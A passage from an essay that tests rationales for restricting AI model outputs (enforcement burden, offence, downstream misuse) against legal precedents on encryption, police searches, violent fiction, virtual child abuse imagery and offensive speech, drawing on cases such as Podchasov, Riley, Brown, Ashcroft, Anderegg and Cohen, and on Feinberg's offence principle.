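Bernstein wanted to publish a method of encryption. Even if courts fully accepted that code is speech, a right to publish a method wouldn't obviously give a messaging company the right to run a service that it cannot unlock for the police.

### Podchasov v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) deals with that second question. In 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to hand over whatever it needed to decrypt the messages of six users who were suspected of terrorism-related activities and had switched on secret chats. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without creating a back door that would weaken encryption for everyone. A Moscow court fined the company, and another ordered the app blocked. Anton Podchasov, an ordinary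 Telegram user, challenged the disclosure order with thirty-four other people, and took his case to the European Court after the Russian courts rejected it.

The judges agreed that Russia was pursuing legitimate aims, including national security and the prevention of crime, and that encryption can complicate criminal investigations. They still found a violation of the right to private life. Decrypting end-to-end encrypted messages would apparently mean weakening the protection of all users, including those who threaten nobody, and criminals could exploit the same back door. The judges therefore found a legal duty to decrypt disproportionate. The Court also condemned the rules in Russia's law that made companies store the contents of all messages for six months and gave the security services direct access to them.

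*Podchasov* is nearly ideal evidence for a critic, because the Court acknowledged that the protection makes investigators' work harder and upheld it anyway. But its reasoning about decryption assumes that opening one suspect's messages would weaken encryption for everyone, a premise the judges hedged with words like "apparently" and "allegedly". If engineers found a way to avoid this, that part of the ruling would not forbid it. The judgment has also done little for Telegram's users in Russia, which had not been a party to the European Convention on Human Rights since 2022, and its reasoning matters more for the countries that remain parties.

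### Governments that want to narrow encryption

Several of those countries belong to the European Union, which has been negotiating a regulation against child sexual abuse since 2022. Opponents call it Chat Control. The European Commission's original proposal covered encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had provisionally agreed to exclude end-to-end encrypted content. An interim regulation adopted in July lets providers scan messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028 but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted ones.

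The provisional agreement may not last. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2 December 2026) describes a leaked document on the latest negotiating positions. Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, now proposes to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the permanent rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning, in which the phone checks a message before encrypting it. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thinks it far from certain that they will.

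They also disagree about whom to scan. Rudl (2026) explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament insists on targeting particular users with a judge's permission, while the Council and Commission want broader scanning. At least nine governments would let providers search everyone's unencrypted messages for known abuse images, new ones and attempts to groom children. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigning piece against the plan, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection organisation, says instead that the technology for matching known images works and preserves privacy.

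Britain has gone further with one company. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to an iCloud account on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the contents even when it receives a lawful request. In February 2025, Apple withdrew the feature for British users after the government served it with a secret order called a technical capability notice. For almost two years, ministers would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed, until the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on 19 November in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). Whether the notice is lawful remains undecided, and Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the hearing on that question will be in the first half of 2027. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over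 the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The British government defends its position by comparing access to online messages with physical searches. A spokesperson told Martin that a judge can authorise the police to enter a criminal's home, open his parcel or search his car, and that "the online world is no different". The reply from *Podchasov* is that a back door in a messaging service affects every user, whereas a search of one man's house leaves his neighbours' doors locked. The spokesperson answered that strict safeguards apply and that the government never has direct access to a company's systems. That answer addresses misuse by officials, but not the risk that a hacker finds the back door.

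Encryption therefore shares the feature that enforcement-burden rationales rely on, and its drawbacks are well documented. Whether supporters of a restriction want to protect encryption depends heavily on who they are. A civil-liberties lawyer and most engineers will. A minister who approved the notice to Apple may well agree that the rationale counts against strong encryption and welcome that conclusion.

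### Privacy: letting some crimes go unproved

In 2009 police in San Diego stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags. They found two guns under the bonnet of his car, arrested him and searched his smartphone without a warrant. It contained a photograph of him in front of a car they suspected had been involved in a shooting a few weeks earlier. Prosecutors used photographs from the phone at his trial, and a jury convicted him of attempted murder and other crimes.

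In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the police generally need a warrant before they search the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "privacy comes at a cost" and acknowledged that the decision would affect the fight against crime, because phones help criminals coordinate and can hold valuable evidence against dangerous people.

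To get a search warrant, an officer must show a judge probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. An officer with only a hunch can't get one, even if the hunch is correct. If the police search anyway, the exclusionary rule often stops prosecutors from using what they found, however clearly it proves guilt. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, complained in 1926 that under such a rule the criminal goes free "because the constable has blundered". American courts have since made exceptions, such as for officers who relied in good faith on a defective warrant, but they have kept the rule because without it the police would have much less reason to respect the limits on searches.

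In *Riley*, the government argued that officers should search a phone at once because it might lock and encrypt its contents, or an accomplice might wipe it remotely. Roberts replied that the Court had seen little evidence that either problem was common. He added that the police could switch the phone off or put it in a bag that blocks radio signals. He still allowed immediate searches in real emergencies, such as when a phone might reveal where a kidnapper has taken a child. A company that cites an enforcement burden could likewise ask how often the problem occurs and what else would solve it.

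*Riley* is also useful because the government's own comparison failed. Its lawyers said that searching the data on a phone was just like searching a wallet or an address book, which officers could already do after an arrest. Roberts answered that this was like treating a ride on horseback as no different from a flight to the moon. A phone holds years of messages, photographs and medical questions, far more than anyone carries in a wallet. The two searches can be described in the same way, but a person loses much more privacy when the phone is searched.

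The core of this protection is well settled in the United States. No justice dissented in *Riley*, and police now routinely get warrants for phones. Its scope is less settled. Lower courts disagree about phone searches at the border, and the Court split five to four in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) when it required a warrant for a week or more of records showing where a phone had been. Other democracies have different rules, but nearly all limit what the police may search, and few supporters of AI restrictions want to abolish those limits. Even the British government, in defending its notice to Apple, assumes that a judge should approve the search of a home.

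Privacy, however, is a weaker match for an AI restriction than encryption is. Search limits restrict what the police may do and don't require a company to supply anything, whereas a critic who wants a model to produce some output wants a company to supply it. Search limits can show that "whatever makes crimes harder to prove must go" is false, but they are less useful for testing a rationale that concerns only what companies should sell.

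### Fiction: the violent games case

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of certain violent video games to anyone under eighteen. The ban covered games that let a player kill, maim or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the games also met other conditions, such as lacking serious literary or artistic value for minors. Shops faced fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

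Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, pointed out that America has no tradition of shielding children from violence in stories. He cited the Grimms' tales, in which the wicked queen is made to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies, and Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven. California argued that games were different because the player takes part. Scalia thought this was a matter of degree, since any good book draws readers in and makes them judge the characters. When a colleague described some revolting games at length, Scalia replied that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression".

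California relied on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others. Scalia objected that nearly all of this research showed correlation, not causation, and that most of the studies had admitted flaws in their methods. At best, he wrote, they linked violent entertainment to tiny effects, such as children making louder noises in the few minutes after playing a violent game than after a peaceful one. Anderson had testified in another case that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violent television, and that he had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny cartoons or looked at a picture of a gun. Scalia argued that if effects of that size justified banning games, they would also justify banning Saturday-morning cartoons, which California did not want to do.

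The other four justices made arguments that defenders of restrictions can use. Justice Alito, joined by Roberts, voted against the law only because it was too vague. He warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one, and thought that playing a realistic killer might affect a teenager quite differently from reading about one. Justice Breyer dissented, listing well over a hundred studies. He read many of them as showing a causal link, and said that judges without training in the subject should defer to the legislature. He also argued that because California could already stop a thirteen-year-old from buying a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, it made little sense to protect the sale to him of a game in which he ties up, tortures and kills her. Justice Thomas dissented because, in his view, the First Amendment as originally understood gave no right to speak to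 children without going through their parents.

Scalia had the stronger argument about consistency, which he made by comparing games with cartoons, but his treatment of the studies depended largely on the burden of proof. California had to prove that games caused harm, so uncertain evidence counted against it. A company may reasonably act on weaker evidence about its own model, provided that it would treat equally strong evidence about its other products the same way.

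### Suits over copycat crimes

Individual victims have tried to prove in court what the studies could not. In March 1995 a couple, Sarah Edmondson and Benjamin Darras, watched Oliver Stone's film *Natural Born Killers* repeatedly, then set off on a drive and shot two people, killing one and paralysing the other, a Louisiana shop assistant named Patsy Byers. Byers sued Stone and the companies behind the film. In 1998 a state appeals court let the suit proceed because she had alleged that the film-makers intended to incite violence. Her family continued the suit after her death, but in 2002 the same court ruled that the film was not incitement and that the First Amendment protected it.

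After a fourteen-year-old killed three girls at a Kentucky school in 1997, their parents sued the companies behind the film *The Basketball Diaries*, in which a character dreams of shooting his classmates, and the makers of several video games the killer had played. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the murders, because only a handful of the millions of people who play shooting games go on to shoot anyone in a classroom. The same court had already rejected a suit by a mother who blamed the books and other materials of the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide.

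American courts have nearly always rejected claims that fiction led to a crime, although they have been less lenient toward instruction manuals for crime. But the crimes were real, and some of the criminals seem to have had a particular story in mind, so fiction is a fair test of a rationale built on anecdotes. If one fraudster's use of a model justified blocking a kind of output, one couple's use of *Natural Born Killers* would also justify withdrawing the film.

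Fiction is a poor test of a rationale with good evidence behind it. A defender who can show that some output measurably increases fraud may reply that nobody has shown anything similar about novels, and *Brown* would support that reply. The comparison needs no studies when the rationale is offence, because everyone agrees that some stories disgust some readers, often intentionally.

Legal protection of fiction for adults is the most settled of the three, at least in the United States, and few defenders of AI restrictions would want to ban crime novels. The protection is less secure for children. Two of the seven justices who voted against California's video game law left room for a better-drafted one, and in Britain it is an offence for a shop to sell an 18-rated game to a child. A critic should therefore compare AI restrictions on adults with novels and films for adults, and use video games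 only in arguments about restrictions on children.

### When the defender accepts the conclusion

Suppose a senior police officer supports the rule against explaining how to remove location data from photographs. He says companies should not provide anything that puts evidence out of reach. The critic mentions encrypted messaging, and the officer replies that companies should stop providing that too. His position is consistent, so the critic cannot press the comparison any further. Repeating it with WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage would not help, because the officer's reason for rejecting one applies equally to the others.

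The critic could instead compare encryption with limits on police searches, which also leave some evidence out of reach. The officer will probably say that he supports warrants because they allow a judge to let the police in, whereas nobody can let them into an encrypted chat. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes his principle. He now objects only to things that put evidence where even a judge cannot reach it.

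The critic can then compare encryption with older practices. A judge usually can't obtain a client's confidential talk with his lawyer, or a letter that the recipient burned after reading. If the officer would still allow these, he has to explain why they differ from an encrypted message. He might say that legal advice has a special value, or that burning letters is slow and rare while encryption protects millions of conversations automatically. The critic learns from either answer what the officer cares about, and the second may not apply to removing location data from the photographs, if few people ever ask a model how to do it. If the officer would give up lawyers' confidentiality as well, hardly any of his allies will agree with him.

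How closely the comparisons match the AI case matters more than how many there are, since one relevant difference can defeat several at once. The critic also has to apply the principle as the defender last stated it in every comparison. Otherwise, the defender can fairly object that each comparison attacks a different claim.

The table gives the best starting comparison for each of the three most common rationales, and another to try if the defender is willing to restrict the first practice too. Downstream misuse has two rows because an output can give someone either the idea for a crime or the means to commit it.

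| Rationale | Best comparison | What they share | If the defender gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement burden | End-to-end encrypted messaging | Something lawful keeps evidence from the police | Search limits, then a client's talks with a lawyer |
| Offence | Violent or shocking fiction for adults | The content disgusts people who encounter it | News photographs of war |
| Downstream misuse: the output gives someone an idea | Films and novels that criminals have imitated | Someone chooses to copy what they saw or read | News reports of real crimes |
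| Downstream misuse: the output gives someone the means | End-to-end encrypted messaging | Honest people and criminals get the same practical help | Telephones and cars |

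## Testing the enforcement-burden rationale

American courts have examined the enforcement-burden rationale most closely in cases about sexual images of children who do not exist. The government argues that realistic computer-made images help people who possess photographs of real abuse escape punishment, because prosecutors can no longer prove that the child in a photograph is real. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2002. In August 2026 a federal appeals court followed that decision, with misgivings, in a case about AI-generated images.

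### Why the law bans images of real children

The ban on sexual images of real children has a different basis. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld New York's law against distributing such images and held that the First Amendment does not protect them. The images are a permanent record of a child's abuse, so circulating them injures the child again, and selling them gives people a financial motive to abuse more children.

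The *Ferber* rule applies whether or not the images are obscene. Material is obscene in American law if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. States may ban the sale of obscene material, but the Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that they may not punish people for merely keeping it at home. Officers searching Stanley's home for evidence of illegal bookmaking had found three reels of film, and Georgia prosecuted him for possessing them. The Court wrote that a state "has no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own ...", what to read or watch.

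Georgia argued that obscene films might lead to sexual crimes. The Court replied that a state could not ban chemistry books just because a reader might use them to make homemade spirits. In an early enforcement-burden argument, Georgia also claimed that it had to ban possession because intent to distribute is hard to prove. The Court was not convinced that this difficulty existed and said it would not justify the ban even if it did.

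In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a man convicted of keeping four photographs of real adolescents at home relied on *Stanley* and lost. The Court said Georgia had sought to protect Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio sought to protect children by destroying the market for the images. Cavedon (2026) argues that even people who think criminal law should generally punish only violations of rights can support a ban on possessing such images.

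Enforcement was part of the Court's reasoning in *Ferber*. The Court thought that punishing sellers might be the only practical way to stop the abuse of children. But the films being sold were products of that abuse, unlike a computer-generated image of a child who does not exist.

### The government's four arguments in *Ashcroft*

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down this extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). It was not limited to obscene material and could have covered a film of *Romeo and Juliet* with adult actors. *Ferber* did not support it, because making these images did not involve abusing a child.

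The first of the government's four further reasons was that offenders might show the images to children to persuade them to take part in sexual activity. Justice Kennedy, writing for the Court, replied that people can misuse many innocent things, such as cartoons, video games and candy. The government may punish an adult who gives unsuitable material to a child, but it may not ban that material for all other adults.

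The second reason was that the images strengthen offenders' desires and encourage them to commit abuse. Kennedy answered that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse.

Third, the government said that virtual images belong to the same market as real ones and keep it going. Kennedy found this implausible because, if the two were interchangeable, few pornographers would risk prison by abusing real children when a computer image would do. His answer is also a guess about how criminals behave, since some buyers may want real images because they are real.

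The fourth reason was the enforcement burden. Experts might be unable to tell whether a picture showed a real child, so the government wanted to prohibit such pictures whether or not a real child appeared in them. Kennedy wrote that this "turns the First Amendment upside down", because the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech". Under the Court's earlier cases, letting some unlawful speech go unpunished is better than silencing lawful speech along with it.

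The government suggested that the law merely made defendants prove that their images were lawful. Kennedy pointed out that someone who did not make an image may be unable to find out who is in it. The law also gave no such defense to people charged only with possession, or to those who made their images entirely by computer.

Kennedy wrote for a majority of five. Justice O'Connor, Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Scalia would have upheld the ban on realistic computer-made images. Rehnquist thought the Court should defer to Congress's finding that technology would soon make the laws on real images nearly impossible to enforce.

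### *United States v. Anderegg*

In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law that covers only obscene depictions of minors but applies even if the minor does not exist. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man with a background in software and AI. In October 2023 Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children and had explained how he made them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people can run on their own computers. Police traced the account to Anderegg and searched his home. The government says he generated hundreds of such images, and it concedes that the ones he is charged over show no actual child.

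In *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under sixteen, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the judge on 25 August 2026, and the other three charges remain.

The government tried to distinguish *Stanley* by arguing that Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines. The judges replied that Stanley's film reels almost certainly had too. They also refused to limit *Stanley* to images of adults, because its reasoning depended on the privacy of the home rather than on what the films showed.

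The remaining question was whether protecting children could override *Stanley*, as it had in *Osborne*. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that the images might make abuse seem normal, that banning them would shrink the market for real ones, and that prosecutors could no longer tell real images from virtual ones. It added that investigators would waste time searching for children who do not exist. The Seventh Circuit found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each argument in *Ashcroft*, and an appeals court must follow the Supreme Court even when it has doubts.

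A critic should therefore not cite *Anderegg* as a second independent verdict against the rationale, because the judges did not decide that *Ashcroft* was right. Judge Lee wrote both the main opinion and a concurrence, which are printed together in law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). In the concurrence, he and Judge Kolar asked the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case, noting that AI images have become virtually indistinguishable from photographs, as some justices predicted in 2002.

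Commentators have made similar requests. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) wants the Supreme Court to clarify the law. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) argues that the *Ashcroft* Court could not have imagined AI images on this scale and that its reasoning at least deserves another look. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of a rehearing or of a petition to the Supreme Court.

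### The same argument applied to encryption and searches

The courts asked whether the Constitution permits the government's argument. Whether it proves too much is a separate question, and to answer it we have to write out the principle behind the argument:

1. Governments should forbid anything that makes crimes against children harder to detect or prove.
2. Realistic images of children who do not exist make those crimes harder to prove.
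3. So governments should forbid those images.

With encryption as the comparison practice, it becomes:

1. Governments should forbid anything that makes crimes against children harder to detect or prove.
2. End-to-end encrypted messaging makes those crimes harder to detect.
3. So governments should forbid end-to-end encrypted messaging.

And with limits on police searches:

1. Governments should forbid anything that makes crimes against children harder to detect or prove.
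2. Insisting on a warrant before a search makes those crimes harder to detect.
3. So governments should forbid people to insist on a warrant.

Anderegg's case supports the second line of the encryption argument. Meta could report the images because it could see what he had sent. If the messages had been end-to-end encrypted, Meta could not have checked them on its servers, and the police might never have heard of him. Virtual images mainly burden the police after they have found something, whereas encryption can prevent them from finding anything. Someone who thinks the burden alone justifies a ban therefore has at least as good a reason to ban encryption.

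The natural reply is that encryption and warrants are valuable, while obscene images of children have, by legal definition, no serious value. This reply is much stronger for the 2003 law than for the 1996 one, because the 1996 law could have covered serious films. But it changes the principle to one under which governments should forbid things of little value if they make serious crimes harder to detect or prove.

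The narrower principle would not restrict encryption, but it can still be tested against fiction. Suppose a low-budget horror film looks so much like a recording of a real murder that detectives spend a week checking whether the actress is alive. Most people would not ban such films for that reason, even if they thought them worthless. A defender can fairly answer that these films are rare and that the police soon find the actress. But the argument then depends on the size of the burden, and the defender must show that it is large.

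Defenders can also point out that governments already regulate lawful activities to help the police. Cars must carry number plates, and American banks must report large cash deposits. These rules show that an enforcement burden can justify some requirements, but they leave people free to drive and to deposit money. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring image generators to put a hidden mark in every image, though a determined offender running the software at home could probably remove the mark.

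The rationale also fits the 2003 law badly, because that law covers drawings and cartoons. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review Eddie Seaton's conviction, which they say was for a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. Prosecutors could easily prove that a cartoon is not a photograph, so Congress must have had another reason for including cartoons.

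### Justice Thomas's narrower claim

Justice Thomas, who agreed in *Ashcroft* that the 1996 law was invalid, offered the best way to repair this rationale in a separate opinion. He thought the enforcement burden was the government's most persuasive reason, but the government could not name a single defendant who had escaped conviction by claiming that his images were computer-generated. If technology ever made it impossible to enforce the laws on real images, Thomas wrote, the government should be able to restrict virtual ones, with a suitable defense for the accused or some other narrow limit.

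Stated as a principle, his claim is roughly that a government may restrict a narrow category of lawful material if it otherwise could not enforce the law against a grave crime. This is far more demanding than the original, because it is not enough that prosecution has become harder.

Whether the repaired principle covers encryption depends on what "impossible" means. If it means that some guilty people will escape, virtual images may well meet the condition, but encryption does too, because there must be cases in which the only evidence is in messages that nobody can unlock. Search limits would also meet it, since courts sometimes exclude evidence that would have convicted someone. On this reading, the repaired principle still proves too much, unless the requirement of a narrow restriction rules out these cases.

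If "impossible" means that the law as a whole has stopped working, encryption does not meet the condition, because police still have other ways to investigate. This is the better reading of Thomas, who wrote about enforcing the laws rather than winning every case. But prosecutors would then have to show that enforcement has broken down to that extent in cases about real images.

The requirement that a restriction be narrow does separate the two practices. Opening one suspect's encrypted messages would apparently weaken everyone's security, as the judges in *Podchasov* found, whereas a ban on obscene virtual images would not affect other pictures. A government could add a defense for anyone who shows how an image was made. A person who made the image himself could show this more easily now than in 2002, since he may still have the model, the prompt and the settings. The defense would not help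 someone who received the image from a stranger.

Thomas's principle therefore holds up under the comparison, provided its supporters read "impossible" strictly and would accept an equally narrow restriction on encryption if encryption ever met the same condition. For example, they might have to accept a law requiring an individual suspect to unlock his own messages. They also still need to show that the condition is met.

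### How much strain AI images put on investigators

Judge Lee suggests in his concurrence that the day Thomas described may have arrived. He cites congressional testimony from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects technology companies' reports of suspected abuse images. NCMEC says that even images of nonexistent children take up investigators' time and make it harder to identify real victims. Lee also cites a warning that offenders can alter photographs of real children to look computer-generated.

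Investigators were already overloaded. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), NCMEC received roughly 36.2 million reports in 2023. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn (2024) predicted that AI-generated CSAM would add to the load because platforms would report all of it, including images that the First Amendment protects.

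Enforcement is under real strain, but this evidence does not show that it has become impossible. The 36.2 million reports cover every kind of suspected material, so the figure does not show how much AI has added. The concurrence also does not name a defendant who was acquitted because a jury thought his photographs might be AI-generated, which is the evidence Thomas found missing in 2002. Lee himself said the record in *Anderegg* was too thin to settle these questions.

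A ban on possessing virtual images would relieve prosecutors of having to prove that the child was real, but investigators would still have to find out, because a real child might need rescuing. The ban could spare investigators that work only by deterring people from making the images, and making obscene ones is already a federal crime. Most of the reports also come from material that people send or store online, so a file kept on a laptop is unlikely to produce one. The strain on NCMEC is therefore a better argument for stopping production and distribution than for punishing possession at home.

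### Reasons that do not depend on the enforcement burden

Several other reasons for restricting these images would still apply even if every investigator could immediately tell a real photograph from a fake. The simplest is that some AI images show identifiable children. An offender can alter an ordinary photograph of a real girl to make it sexual. *Ashcroft* did not rule on such altered images, but noted that they affect the interests of real children and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Pfefferkorn says that the First Amendment does not protect faked pornography of real teenage girls.

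A statute can still fail to cover such images. A Colorado teenager allegedly used AI to make three classmates appear nude. *Colorado Child Porn Law Didn't Ban Deepfake Porn Until Recent Amendments* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that state law did not then cover the alleged conduct. Legislators can close this gap without appealing to the burden on police, because the classmates are real people who have been wronged.

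Lee's concurrence gives another reason, based on training data. He cites research that found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators, and suggests that demand for AI images could therefore increase demand for real ones to train on. This would reverse Kennedy's market argument, in which fake images replace real ones, and revive the concern behind *Osborne*. The worry is plausible, but finding abuse images in a dataset does not show that anyone seeks out more of them for training. The government also had not raised the point in the appeal.

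PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, a child-protection group's response to *Anderegg*, argues more broadly that AI images are not created "in a vacuum" because the model learned from existing ones. Taken alone, this proves too much. A model trained on a contaminated dataset also uses what it learned from that dataset to draw cats, and nobody would ban those pictures. The claim is a strong reason to remove abuse images from training data and to stop using models trained on them. To condemn a particular output, supporters of the claim would have to show that the abuse images contributed to that output in some special way.

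Restrictions on distribution have a separate basis too. In *Stanley*, the Court noted that obscene material in circulation may reach children or people who do not want to see it, which is not a danger when a man keeps a film in his desk. Courts later held that the right to possess obscene material at home does not include a right to buy or receive it. According to Harris (2009), another appeals court upheld the conviction of Dwight Whorley, who had downloaded obscene drawings of fictional minors, because receiving them over the internet counted as commerce rather than mere possession.

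The courts most clearly wanted better evidence for the grooming rationale. The *Anderegg* judges accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and thought realistic virtual ones might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games in Kennedy's comparison. *Ashcroft* had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. But the *Anderegg* judges compared the government's new brief with the one from the earlier case and found the same arguments with no more support.

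They also reviewed some of the research and found it inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9 per cent of people sentenced for possession offences had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. That does not show that the images caused the conduct, and according to the Commission's 2012 report, most research suggested that viewing such images does not cause sex offences without other risk factors. Neither finding measures how often offenders show virtual images to children. The law can punish that act directly, and Anderegg is charged with transferring images to a minor.

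### A company's absolute ban

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec prohibits sexual content involving minors in every context, and OpenAI has no reason to relax that rule just because the enforcement-burden rationale fails. *Anderegg* protects a man who keeps images on his own laptop. But a company that generates an image on its servers and sends it to a customer is supplying it, and *Stanley* does not give the customer a right to be supplied.

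OpenAI can also act on evidence that would not satisfy a court. It may reasonably decide that a risk of helping someone groom a child or sexualise a classmate's photograph outweighs whatever a customer would lose from a refusal.

The enforcement burden could not explain all of OpenAI's ban, because the ban also covers text, and nobody mistakes a written story for a photograph of a real child. To defend the ban on text, OpenAI would need a reason that applies to words, such as the risk that an offender will use a story in grooming. A critic could then test that reason against published novels about abuse.

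## Testing the offence rationale

Some people would stop a model from writing a gory or explicit story simply because it is disgusting, whether or not it could help anyone commit a crime. Their argument is short:

1. Companies should not produce anything that offends people.
2. This story would offend people.
3. So the company should not produce this story.

Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses* (1988) offended Muslims in many countries. Monty Python's film *Life of Brian* (1979) offended enough Christians that several British councils kept it out of cinemas, and Martin Luther's pamphlets offended the Pope. If causing offence were enough to justify restricting a work, all of these could be restricted, along with nearly all serious fiction, satire and religious dissent, because almost all of it offends somebody. Anyone who relies on offence therefore needs a principle that separates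 serious cases from the rest.

### Feinberg's offence principle

Joel Feinberg worked out such a principle in *Offense to Others* (1985). He held that preventing serious offence to others is always a good reason for a criminal law if the law would probably work and is probably necessary, though other reasons can outweigh it. He counted only offence that wrongs the person who feels it.

Feinberg asks readers to imagine riding a crowded bus that they cannot leave without paying another fare and probably arriving late. The other passengers do one revolting thing after another, such as eating live insects. This injures nobody, but most readers will agree that they have some claim not to be made to sit through it.

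Feinberg judged how serious an offence is by how intense it is, how long it lasts and how widely people would share the reaction. A stench that sickens everyone on a bus for an hour is more serious than a rude badge that annoys one passenger for a moment. Offence counts for less if people can easily avoid it, and for nothing if they chose to risk it, so someone who buys a ticket to a horror film can't complain about the blood. Feinberg also discounted reactions that come from unusual sensitivity, because otherwise the most easily upset people would determine what everyone else may do.

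Feinberg weighed the seriousness of the offence against how much the conduct matters to the person doing it and how valuable it is to society. The case for restriction is stronger if that person could easily do the same thing at another time or place, or is acting out of spite. Feinberg gave opinions special protection because he thought their offensiveness could never justify silencing them, although the manner of expressing them sometimes could. For example, the law could stop a heretic from shouting his views through a megaphone outside a church at midnight, but not from publishing them.

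Feinberg's principle spares *The Satanic Verses*. Hardly anyone reads a long novel by accident, and a reader who hates it can close it.

### Offence at what people do in private

Feinberg distinguished nuisances such as bad smells from what he called profound offence. The many Holocaust survivors living in Skokie, Illinois, felt profound offence when American Nazis planned to march there in 1977. People feel it because they believe the conduct is wrong, and they can feel it without witnessing the conduct. A devout person may be sickened to learn that a stranger is desecrating a sacred object in private.

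A story in a private chat can offend outsiders only in this second way, through the bare knowledge that people ask for such things. Feinberg thought such knowledge could not normally justify a ban. The person it disturbs believes the act is wrong, but she doesn't believe it wrongs her personally. The offence principle therefore doesn't apply, and a ban would have to rest on legal moralism, the view that the law may punish immorality even when it has no victim. Feinberg rejected that view. If the story were about her, she would have a personal grievance and the argument would be different.

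H. L. A. Hart had already shown in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that the bare-knowledge rationale proves too much. If distress at knowing what others do were enough reason to forbid it, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously objected to. A 1958 Gallup poll found that just 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. Many of the rest were no doubt distressed to know that such couples existed, and by this reasoning their distress would have been a good argument for the bans that many states still had.

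### The same story in two places

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot for an explicit story about two fictional adults and reads it alone. Someone else then posts exactly the same text, without a warning, in a public feed where people are looking for local news. Feinberg's factors give different results:

| Factor | Requested in a private chat | Posted unasked in a public feed |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity and duration | None for the reader, who wants it | Strong for some people, but usually brief |
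| Extent | Nobody but the reader sees it | Perhaps thousands of people |
| Avoidability | He need not ask, and can stop reading | People can scroll on, but only after seeing some of it |
| Consent | He asked for it | Nobody agreed to see it |
| Unusual sensitivity | Does not arise | Rules out people whom a kiss would upset, but not most of the others |
| Value | Enjoyment, and perhaps literary merit | The same for any reader who likes it |
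| Other times and places | He has already chosen one that bothers nobody | An adult site, or a post that hides the text behind a warning |
| Motive | Entertainment | Entertainment, or a wish to shock |

Changing one factor at a time shows that consent and avoidability matter most. If the poster hides the text behind a warning, only people who choose to read it will see it, and the public case becomes much like the private one. If the chatbot produces the explicit story for a user who asked for a gentle romance, that user has a real complaint even though he is alone.

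The words are identical in every version, so a rule about the words alone cannot separate the versions that offend from those that don't. The offence rationale supports warnings, filters and a default against showing people offensive material unexpectedly, but it gives a company no reason to refuse an adult who has asked for the story. The company may fear that he will post it, but that is a worry about misuse, which depends on what he later chooses to do.

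### *Cohen v. California*

American law reached a similar result in the case of Paul Robert Cohen. In April 1968 he wore a jacket with the words "Fuck the Draft" in a corridor of the Los Angeles County Courthouse, where women and children were present. A court sentenced him to thirty days in jail for disturbing the peace by offensive conduct.

The Supreme Court overturned his conviction by five votes to four in *Cohen v. California* (1971). Justice Harlan wrote that people in the corridor could protect themselves by looking away. A government may silence a speaker to protect an unwilling audience only if he invades their privacy in an essentially intolerable manner. Harlan also argued that California's principle proved too much, calling it "inherently boundless" and asking how anyone could distinguish this word from any other offensive word. He went further than Feinberg in doubting that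 a government could ban offensive ways of speaking without also suppressing ideas.

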